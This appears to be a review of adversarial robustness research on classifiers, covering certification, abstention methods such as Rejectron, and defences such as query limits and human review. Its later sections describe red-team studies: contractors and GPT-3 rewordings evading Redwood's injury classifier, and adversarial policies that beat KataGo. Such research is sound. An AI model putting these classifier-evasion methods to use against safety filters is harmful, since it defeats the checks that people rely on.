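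During training, "no answer" always counts as wrong, which pushes the network to keep its boundaries away from the training examples. On MNIST, with an L2 radius of 1.58, Leino and colleagues obtained correct and certified answers for 63% of images. They also proved that if limits on steepness measured around each point can certify a finite set of points, some other function can certify the same points with one limit for the entire input space. A single limit therefore need not be too strict, even if the original network is steep in some places, but training may not find that other function.

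### Consistent and wrong

Global robustness is defined by comparing a classifier's labels with each other, not with the correct labels. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is therefore globally robust at any radius. Suppose another classifier adds up weighted pixel values and outputs "stop sign" if the total is positive. The certified radius at an image is its distance from the decision boundary, so the images farthest from the boundary on either side have the largest radii, whether or not they look like road signs. An image of coloured static could be labelled "stop sign" with a large certified radius.

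Leino and colleagues would ideally reserve "no answer" for inputs that don't resemble the data, but their definition doesn't require a network to give it for those inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, also check meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful inputs. They check whether the network's label for the noise is stable, even though no label for it would be correct.

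An attacker who can choose any input can submit one that the classifier gets wrong even when the input is changed slightly. A test set attack takes as many tries as it would against any other classifier with the same test error. A stable error may even be more useful to the attacker, since it is more likely to persist after the input is printed and photographed.

Global robustness helps against an attacker who can choose the seed but may change it only slightly. Such an attacker would normally look for fragile seeds, which a small perturbation pushes over a boundary. If the network's "no answer" strip is wide enough, no permitted perturbation can change a correct label to a wrong one. The attacker can then use only seeds the network already gets wrong and seeds inside the strip, which a small change may move into a region with the wrong label.

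### How large a network can be checked

A network with a known limit on how sharply its output can change with its input needs no separate verification, whatever its size. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter networks have such a limit, so one could add a "no answer" class to them too. Verifying an ordinary network after training is still possible only if the network is small.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, raised the size of network that can be verified from 15 ReLUs to 500. Their tool tracks the difference between two inputs as they pass through the network together, which gives much tighter bounds than following each separately. They use a confidence threshold to make the exception near the decision boundaries. In the strict version, if the network labels an input with confidence above the threshold, every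 neighbouring input must get the same label. In the milder version, two neighbours must get the same label only if the network's confidence is above the threshold for both. The milder version suits a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person.

The table gives the lowest threshold, among those tested, for which the tool found a proof within two hours.

| Network's task | ReLUs | Inputs | Distance | Strict version | Milder version |
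|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying particles at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Recognising activities from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

These distances are tiny. The activity sensors' readings run from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is half a percent of the range. At that distance and a threshold of 60%, the tool found two neighbouring inputs to which the network confidently gave different labels. For the aircraft network, the proofs cover only part of the input range.

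Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, checked networks with up to 9,518 neurons for what they call global robustness, but their image tests still used a fixed starting input. They let each pixel of a given image vary by between 2 and 12 of 256 brightness levels and compared pairs of inputs within those ranges. The property they checked limits how much one output can change but doesn't require the label to stay the same. Together with the older method it builds on, their tool solved 319 of 817 problems and left the rest undecided after time limits of seven minutes to two hours. For the largest network, it solved 50 of 156.

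Testing on samples is faster but can miss the worst cases. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen looked for the lowest confidence at which blackening a small square in the middle of an image could no longer make an MNIST network classify a "2" as a "3". They measured confidence as the gap between the network's two highest scores. Their verifier found the exact value within three hours, while sampling from the dataset or at random gave an estimate of about a third of that value. The network could therefore be fooled on inputs where it was far more confident than on any of the sampled inputs that fooled it.

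### How much depends on the training run

Another weakness of local certificates is that they can differ greatly between networks trained in the same way. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their accuracy was almost identical, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The researchers then tried to prove each network robust around the same 100 test images, with a time limit of five minutes per image. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, they succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

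Le and Cao compared this with 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 points, none of which reported confidence intervals. The comparison is a reason for caution about those claims, but it does not refute them. Le and Cao's networks were not trained for robustness, whereas methods such as Hu and colleagues' train for certification directly and may vary much less. The radius with the largest spread was also one at which about half the proofs succeeded, so small differences between networks could change whether the proof succeeded for many images.

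Choosing the best of several training runs doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers split the 100 MNIST images into halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a network with many certificates on one set of images could easily have an unremarkable number on another.

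## Defences against an attacker who may submit anything

An attacker who can submit any input can avoid the regions that adversarial training and certificates protect. More training data shrinks the unprotected regions. But no classifier that must label every input can be guaranteed to be right on all of them, because the training data leaves some correct labels undetermined.

### Learning an interval from incomplete data

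Suppose a classifier has to learn which numbers lie in an unknown interval. The training data shows that 4, 5 and 6 are inside and 1 and 9 are outside. The upper end could be anywhere between 6 and 9, so the data doesn't determine whether 7.5 is inside. With plenty of training data, ordinary inputs rarely fall in such gaps, so a wrong guess there does little harm. But an attacker can submit 7.5 a thousand times, and if a fixed classifier that must answer gets 7.5 wrong, it will do so every time.

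A classifier that may abstain can refuse all numbers in the two gaps and make no errors. Allowing a classifier to abstain is called selective classification, an idea that goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. The "no answer" class of globally robust networks is also a form of abstention, but it covers the strips along decision boundaries, not the gaps in the data.

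Abstention alone isn't enough. Suppose all 1,000 training numbers are outside the interval. The interval must then fit into a gap between neighbouring training numbers, but it could be any gap. A classifier that refused inputs in every gap would refuse almost every future input, including the ordinary ones.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this problem by letting the classifier see the test inputs, without labels, before it decides what to refuse. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs. The classifier refuses all those in any gap that contains more than 20, and answers "outside" for the rest. Since the interval fits into one gap, the classifier makes at most 20 errors, whatever the attacker submits. If the test inputs are ordinary, the chance that the classifier refuses any of them is below 1 in 1,000. If an attacker submits one number 1,000 times, all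 the copies fall in the same gap and the classifier refuses them.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser, who had also co-written the 1988 paper on signature forgery, and her colleagues proved a similar guarantee for much broader classes of rules. They assume that the correct labels follow some rule f in a known class C, and that this rule stays the same after training. The attacker and the developer then move in turn:

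1. The developer trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the ordinary source, P.
2. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, takes n fresh inputs from P and replaces as many as they like with anything at all.
3. The developer's algorithm, Rejectron, sees the resulting batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject.

To decide which inputs to reject, Rejectron searches C for a rule that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

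Few errors can remain at that point, because f is one of the rules that Rejectron could have picked. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with it on all those inputs, and the algorithm would have continued. Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs. It never rejects a training example, and it finishes within 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch. A rejection region built from so few rules is unlikely to contain none of the n training examples but many new inputs from the same source.

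The exact limit depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

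With δ = 1%, the limit for intervals is 7.6% if n is 10,000 and 0.9% if n is a million. For flat boundaries between images of 784 pixels, d is 785, and the limit with a million examples is 18%. Once d exceeds about 24,000, the limit for a million examples is above 100% and guarantees nothing, and d is far larger than that for large neural networks.

The error here shrinks with the square root of d/n, whereas in ordinary learning it shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples, and the test batch has to grow as well. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat this rate for every class. They also showed that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, an algorithm can't guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

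### Repeated letters

Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the approach on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, their attacker found one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier selective classifier that decides what to reject without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the mixture. The second figure presumably covers only the attacker's half, since the other half was ordinary letters.

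They used a simplified version of their own method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish the batch from the training data and rejects inputs that clearly come from the batch. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it accepted. The attack was easy to spot, since thousands of near-identical images stand out in any batch. An attacker with 24,000 distinct errors would be a harder test.

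### What an attacker can still do

The guarantee puts no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the classifier rejects. If the attacker replaces 30% of the batch with inputs unlike anything in the training data, the classifier may have to reject that entire 30%. Causing these rejections can be the aim of the attack, because if people check every rejected input, the attacker can give them more work than they can handle.

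Honest users can also submit unusual inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which would show no signs of COVID-19. Rejecting scans that do show it is better than misreading them, but the patients still have to wait for a doctor. The researchers warn that a classifier may reject people more often if they belong to groups that are rare in the training data, and that developers may use abstention as an excuse not to collect better data.

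A limit on the error rate gives weaker protection against an attacker with a fixed starting input. A 1% limit still allows 10,000 errors in a batch of a million, and the attacker's one input may be among them. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, say that their abstention method isn't robust to small perturbations, although it may abstain on a perturbed input instead of misclassifying it. Whether abstaining stops the attack depends on how the system handles abstentions. For example, a spammer fails if the filter treats an abstention as spam, but succeeds if it delivers the message.

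### Cheaper and faster versions

Kalai and Kanade reduced the amount of data needed by setting a price for abstention. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to make the worst possible total cost as low as it can. The average cost per input is then at most

α × (share of inputs the attacker replaced) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

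For the 784-pixel images with a million examples, the second term is about 3.3%, compared with the 18% limit for Rejectron. If the attacker replaces a tenth of the batch and α is 0.1, the first term adds one percentage point. The guarantees differ, however, because Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by limiting only the total cost, without separately limiting how many ordinary inputs the algorithm rejects.

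Computing time is another obstacle. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data, which is intractable in the worst case even for some simple classes. Developers can train a neural network instead, but then they lose the guarantee. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced the subroutine with an easier one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, handles the inputs that h labels 0 separately from those it labels 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out test inputs that clearly don't come from the training source. They proved that no easier kind of subroutine would work, and found evidence that even simple rules of the form "all of these features are present" remain hard to learn in this setting.

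Algorithms can be faster if the training data follows a simple distribution. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) assumed that the training data follows a bell curve in every direction or consists of random bits, but they assumed nothing about the attacker's inputs. For flat boundaries and several other classes, they gave the first algorithms whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

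Without such an assumption, learning flat boundaries is probably intractable, even for a classifier that only has to accept or reject the whole batch. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. They also found that an efficient algorithm exists for flat boundaries, whatever the training data looks like, if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before the test.

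### One input at a time

An email filter can't wait for a million messages before classifying any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the algorithm at intervals. A website could, for example, flag suspicious images once a day and take them down later, though the attacker's images would stay up until then.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier that must respond to each input as it arrives. Before each round, the attacker decides whether to inject an input of their choice or let an ordinary one through. The classifier answers or abstains, then learns the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

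To see how abstention helps, suppose that ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends on whether the input is above an unknown threshold. The labels seen so far always leave a gap in which the threshold must lie. An attacker can keep submitting the midpoint of that gap, where either label is possible, so a classifier that cannot abstain might make any number of errors.

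Over a million inputs, a classifier that may abstain can limit its errors even if an attacker injects more. While the gap is wider than one millionth, the classifier gives the label that would leave the larger part of the gap if correct. Each error therefore at least halves the gap, and after 20 errors it is narrower than a millionth. From then on, the classifier abstains on every input inside the gap, so the attacker cannot cause another error, however many inputs they inject. On average, at most one of the million ordinary inputs will fall inside the gap after that point.

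This strategy requires the developer to know how ordinary inputs are distributed. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proved that, when the distribution is known, a classifier can handle a million inputs with at most about 48d errors and abstain on at most two ordinary inputs on average. In Goel and colleagues' original result, the number of errors grew with d².

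If the developer doesn't know the distribution, the classifier makes many more mistakes. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that for some classes with d = 1, the total number of errors and wrong abstentions must grow at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of inputs. Their attacker divides the stream into about √T periods, each with inputs from a different source. One source, chosen at random, is the ordinary one. The classifier can't tell which, so any abstention may be on an ordinary input.

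*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first method that works with an unknown distribution for every class with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors, against an attacker who plans all the injected inputs in advance. For any α from 0 up to 1, a classifier can keep errors to the order of T^α and wrong abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). For a million inputs, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 errors and 1,000d wrong abstentions, while α = 1/3 reduces the errors to about 100 but raises the wrong abstentions to about 10,000d. Against an attacker who reacts to the classifier's answers, the known results cover only classes with extra structure, such as flat boundaries.

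These models assume that labels are always correct and arrive soon after each input. In Blanchard and colleagues' example, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and receives the answer a moment later. A content filter often never receives the correct label for a message on which it abstained, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that nearly the same trade-off is possible without those labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to labels that are sometimes wrong.

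Like Rejectron, these methods limit the number of errors but don't protect any particular input. Edelman and Goel point out that an attacker may inject many inputs to make someone else's ordinary input fail, and the total error can still be low.

### Narrowing what an attacker can submit

Defenders can also make it harder to get a harmful input to the classifier. For example, a guard who makes everyone show their face at the entrance rules out masks and most other disguises. This limits how far anyone can change their appearance, so it works whether the attackers can send any member of a group or need to get one particular person inside. But it inconveniences people who cover their faces for medical or religious reasons.

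Additional sensors have a similar effect. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the iPhone X's face recognition uses depth as well as intensity images, so a thief needs an object with the right shape instead of a flat photograph. Such an object is harder to make and slower to vary. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a report that hackers had defeated the system, so the extra sensor doesn't rule out an attack. Sensors are just as useful against an attacker who has to start from a given face. Users pay for the hardware, and some may have to try again when a sensor gets a poor reading.

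In malware detection, the equivalent is to use features that a program's author can't easily change. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that even an inaccurate detector may be worthwhile if it relies on such features.

### Query limits and bans

Limiting how many inputs each account may submit slows a black-box attacker, who needs many tries, and has little effect on most legitimate users, who need few. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 1% and each account may submit ten inputs a day. A test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until one is misclassified, then takes 100 tries on average, or ten days from one account. With ten accounts it takes one day, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

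Query limits also help when the starting input is fixed. A limit of a hundred queries would have prevented many of the successes in the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 images, which took thousands of queries each on average. It would have prevented few of the successes in the attack that drew lines across digits. Such limits hinder legitimate heavy users, such as a newsletter publisher who checks thousands of messages.

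Penalties can deter attackers even where a few tries would be enough. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) compares two cases. Someone who approaches a guarded building in glasses designed to fool its face recognition may be arrested on the first attempt. An attacker with fake images, however, can upload many of them from anonymous accounts and see which ones get past a detector. This attacker doesn't much care which image succeeds, because many pictures would damage the same political cause.

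The threat of arrest deters intruders much less if they can buy the same face-recognition system, test it at home and send only someone who can get past it with some pair of glasses. Goodfellow notes that robust accuracy still matters here. If the glasses work for very few people, the group may struggle to find someone with both the right face and the skills for the job.

Bans also affect innocent users. If a site closes an account after one flagged upload, and its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pictures, a million harmless uploads could cause up to 1,000 people to lose their accounts.

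### Human review

A person can check the inputs a classifier rejects, or all of the most important inputs. Yu and Blanchard mention human review for medical diagnoses and a cautious default for content moderation, such as holding back a post. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a guard at a checkpoint could compare the visitor with the picture the face-recognition system returns. An intruder then has to fool both the software and the guard, and would do better with a realistic mask than with patterned glasses.

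Human review is particularly useful if the attacker has to preserve some content. If customers can follow a pirated boxing match, a reviewer can recognise it. The same applies to a single given picture that has to show a particular person. Review is less reliable if the alteration or disguise also fools people. Gilmer and colleagues note that small perturbations can mislead people who have little time to look.

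Legitimate users face delays and lose privacy. Some messages are too private for an operator to show to reviewers. Goldwasser and colleagues give this as one reason for a method that needs no labels from the test batch.

### Retraining after a failure

Once an operator has found an attack, they can add examples of it to the training data. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this gives the defender a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. An attacker whose method doesn't depend on the current model produces inputs of a recognisable kind, which the next model can learn to detect. If the attacker can study the new model and adapt, the advantage disappears. Spammers and filter developers have repeated this cycle for decades.

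Retraining a filter on an input that got past it protects only against repeats, so it comes too late for the first victim. If a pirate's stream of a fight gets through, the fight has already been shown by the time the filter learns to recognise the stream the next day. Retraining is still worthwhile when harassers post the same picture again and again.

According to Goodfellow, updates are so unreliable that they can ruin a working model, which is why developers usually test a model and then freeze it. The attacker may also have chosen some of the new training examples. Goel and colleagues note that an input injected during use can therefore act as an attack on training as well, even if its label is correct.

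### Models that change while in use

Freezing the model creates the weakness that most concerns Goodfellow. After one successful test set attack, an attacker can submit the same input over and over. With a test error r, only the first 1/r tries or so are spent on the search, so over m tries the attacker's success rate is about

(m − 1/r) / m.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test error of 2%, the attacker's success rate over 10,000 tries is about 99.5%. Lowering that rate to 5% would require a test error of about 0.01%, but many tasks contain too many ambiguous inputs for that. Goodfellow therefore disagrees with the recommendation in his earlier paper with Gilmer to concentrate on reducing errors.

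Other fixed defences don't help either. Adversarial training often increases r. A fixed abstention rule lowers r, but the attacker can still repeat any mistake that remains. Randomising the model's answers only complicates the attack. If the correct label isn't the most likely answer for some input, the model gets that input wrong more than half the time, and the attacker can keep submitting it.

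Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing while in use. His simplest example memorises every input and abstains if an input repeats. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the success rate can't exceed r. He called this a "hello world" example, meaning a first demonstration and not a practical security measure, and reported no experiments.

The attacker could get around exact matching by adding a little noise to each copy, and the defender could respond by also rejecting near-copies. The test with repeated letters resembles this situation, and the simplified version of Rejectron caught the copies by comparing the batch with the training data. A white-box attacker can do better by collecting 10,000 different mistakes on their own copy of the model and submitting each one once, for a success rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped that a future model might change so unpredictably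 that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date. He expected such a model to need other measures too, including abstention, query limits and requests for the correct labels of suspicious inputs.

With a fixed starting input, the attacker usually needs only one success, so preventing repeats of a successful attack matters less. But black-box attacks on a given image submit many slightly different versions of it, and a model that abstains on near-copies of earlier inputs could interrupt them. It would also abstain on legitimate duplicates, such as the second copy of an email that a company sends to two customers whose mail programs use the same filter.

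## Contests and red-team studies with attacker-chosen inputs

The guarantees for abstaining classifiers don't extend to large neural networks, so researchers have to test these networks by having people or automated systems attack them with any inputs they choose. They have run such tests with pictures of birds and bicycles, short pieces of fiction, and the board game Go. None of the tests required the attacker to make the network fail on a particular input.

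### Bird or bicycle

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 in which a defender publishes a model that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. An attacker breaks the defence with a single image that every human judge calls a bird and the model confidently calls a bicycle, or the reverse. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) told attackers they could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, edit pictures together or generate new ones. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

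At least three judges look at each image, and all of them must be certain that it shows either a bird or a bicycle but not both, so a picture of a bird riding a bicycle is invalid. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half the picture, with nothing cut off or hidden, and toys, drawings and sculptures don't count. The organisers used these rules to remove many of the attacker's options because they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

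The abstention rule also helps defenders. A model may abstain on everything an attacker sends, provided it correctly labels at least 80% of a private set of clean images. A defence could therefore win by abstaining on any picture that looked unusual, even if it could not recognise a bird from an odd angle.

Ninety days without a confident error is still a demanding standard. Each team may submit only ten images a day, but attackers get the model's code and weights, so they can test any number in private. If they run a million ordinary, unambiguous photographs through a defence, the model needs a confident-error rate below about 0.7 per million to have an even chance of surviving. A developer who sees no errors on 10,000 test images can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, the attackers would find about 300 winning images among their million.

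### A warm-up with given images

Before offering prizes, the organisers ran a warm-up to test their infrastructure and to check that a model could withstand the best existing attacks. They used three fixed methods, all of which altered given images:

- **SPSA** searches an L∞ ball, estimating from repeated queries how the model's confidence changes with the pixels.
- **The spatial attack** tries a grid of rotations and shifts.
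- **The boundary attack** moves along the border between the two labels, looking for an error at a small L2 distance from the original.

Since the altered images kept their original labels, the warm-up needed no judges.

Brown and colleagues expected some entries to beat these particular attacks without being more robust, and built an example. Their "defence" adds a little random noise to each image and rounds the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hides the gradual changes that SPSA measures. Both attacks fail completely, although the model is no better at telling birds from bicycles. The spatial attack still works because it tests every option.

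The contest's public code repository, which Brown and colleagues maintained, lists the following scores. Each is the model's accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning the model may abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Model | Clean images | Spatial attack | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |
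| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two undefended models did well on clean images and failed almost completely under both norm-bounded attacks. Fifteen months after the announcement, Qin and Uesato had a perfect score. But the boundary attack supplied only 100 images, and a model that answers 80 of them without a mistake could still fail on up to 3.7% of such images. The successful entries may also have depended on knowing the attacks in advance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a TRADES model for this contest that was trained to handle rotations, shifts, resizing and more than 17 common types of image corruption.

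The open phase seems never to have run. In their last posted update, written after Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers said they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Brown and colleagues' code has not changed since September 2020. The contest's only results therefore come from fixed attacks on given images, the kind of test it was meant to replace.

### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

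In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a study mainly by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people attacked a classifier with inputs they chose. One language model generated a sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. The classifier, a second, smaller model, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury to a character, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. An injurious sentence that scored below the threshold counted as a failure.

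The attackers were paid contractors, who could write all four sentences themselves, including a fourth sentence that the story-writing model would never have produced. Their only content constraint was that this sentence had to injure someone. The researchers trained the classifier on the results of three rounds of attacks:

1. Contractors wrote texts by hand and submitted those that they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
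2. GPT-3, a larger language model, reworded the successful texts, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

The second round used seeds, since each rewording began from a text that had already worked. In the other two rounds, a contractor could change a text beyond recognition.

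To measure failures on ordinary text, the researchers collected 100,033 new story excerpts, of which people labelled 2,447 injurious. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after all three rounds. That is 0.08% of the injurious excerpts, or about one in 50,000 of all excerpts. The miss rate was this low largely because the researchers set the classifier's threshold at about 0.18%, so low that it also rejected a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Filtering hardly reduced the quality of the stories, as raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time.

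Two misses are too few to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary text. The true share of injurious excerpts that the classifier misses could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The time contractors needed to find a failure was clearer evidence of the training's effect. The table shows averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
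| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

People who could write what they liked, and see the classifier's score as they wrote, found a failure in only 44 minutes without the tool. That was after adversarial training had roughly doubled the time they needed. An attacker limited to ordinary injurious excerpts would have to try about 1,200 of them, on average, to find one that the classifier missed.

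### How bad the failures were

Two contractors who had not written the text checked each tool-assisted attack in the final comparison, and a third settled disagreements. Many of the injuries were debatable. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which one they had fooled. In the worst example against the original classifier, someone says of a character's hand, "It's your only one!" In the worst against the final classifier, a woman who has died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. The final classifier's failures were milder on average, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness.

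The team was less positive in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted in September 2022. One researcher had spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool on a text in which a man snaps something about patrol vehicles and personal watercraft, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the text through. The contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. This rewarded borderline cases, so they rarely produced anything so blatant, and the classifier had few such examples to learn from.

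Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot the contractors' style. Contractors tended to reuse tricks that worked, and the researchers updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to look for new kinds of failure. The classifier hadn't even learned its training material well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts held back for validation, although most of them contained injuries. The team regretted the tone of its first announcement but didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work, since a larger model and a better procedure might have worked better.

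### An opponent that can beat only one player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A Go program's input is the position on the board. An attacker playing against the program may steer the game towards any position that the program handles badly, and that position doesn't have to resemble a given one. But the attacker can't set up a position directly, because every game starts from an empty board and the program places half the stones.

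In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest and evaluate moves, and before each move it searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

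Wang and colleagues gave their attacker grey-box access to KataGo: it could run the network on any position but not see the weights. With a copy of the weights, it could have won half the games by letting KataGo play itself. Winning alone also wouldn't count as an attack, since anyone with enough computing power could train a better player. They therefore wanted an opponent that beat KataGo but lost to players whom KataGo would beat, so that its wins had to come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

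The attacking program began with a randomly initialised network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the researchers started with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

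The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not avoid capture. KataGo passed too early, the attacker then passed too, and most of KataGo's territory scored nothing. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

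A new attacker trained against the corrected program found a deeper flaw. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

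The attacking program was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but people could learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have used the method to beat both.

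### Training on known attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attack lost all 50 games against the new network at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for about half as long again, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

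Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after KataGo's developers had trained for longer and added more positions. They also tested two other defences: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The table gives the attacker's win rate against each defence and the computation used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train the defended program. This share includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one was built from.

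| Program under attack | Attack | KataGo-style search, visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
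| | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the original attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues' later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers that figure to 10%.

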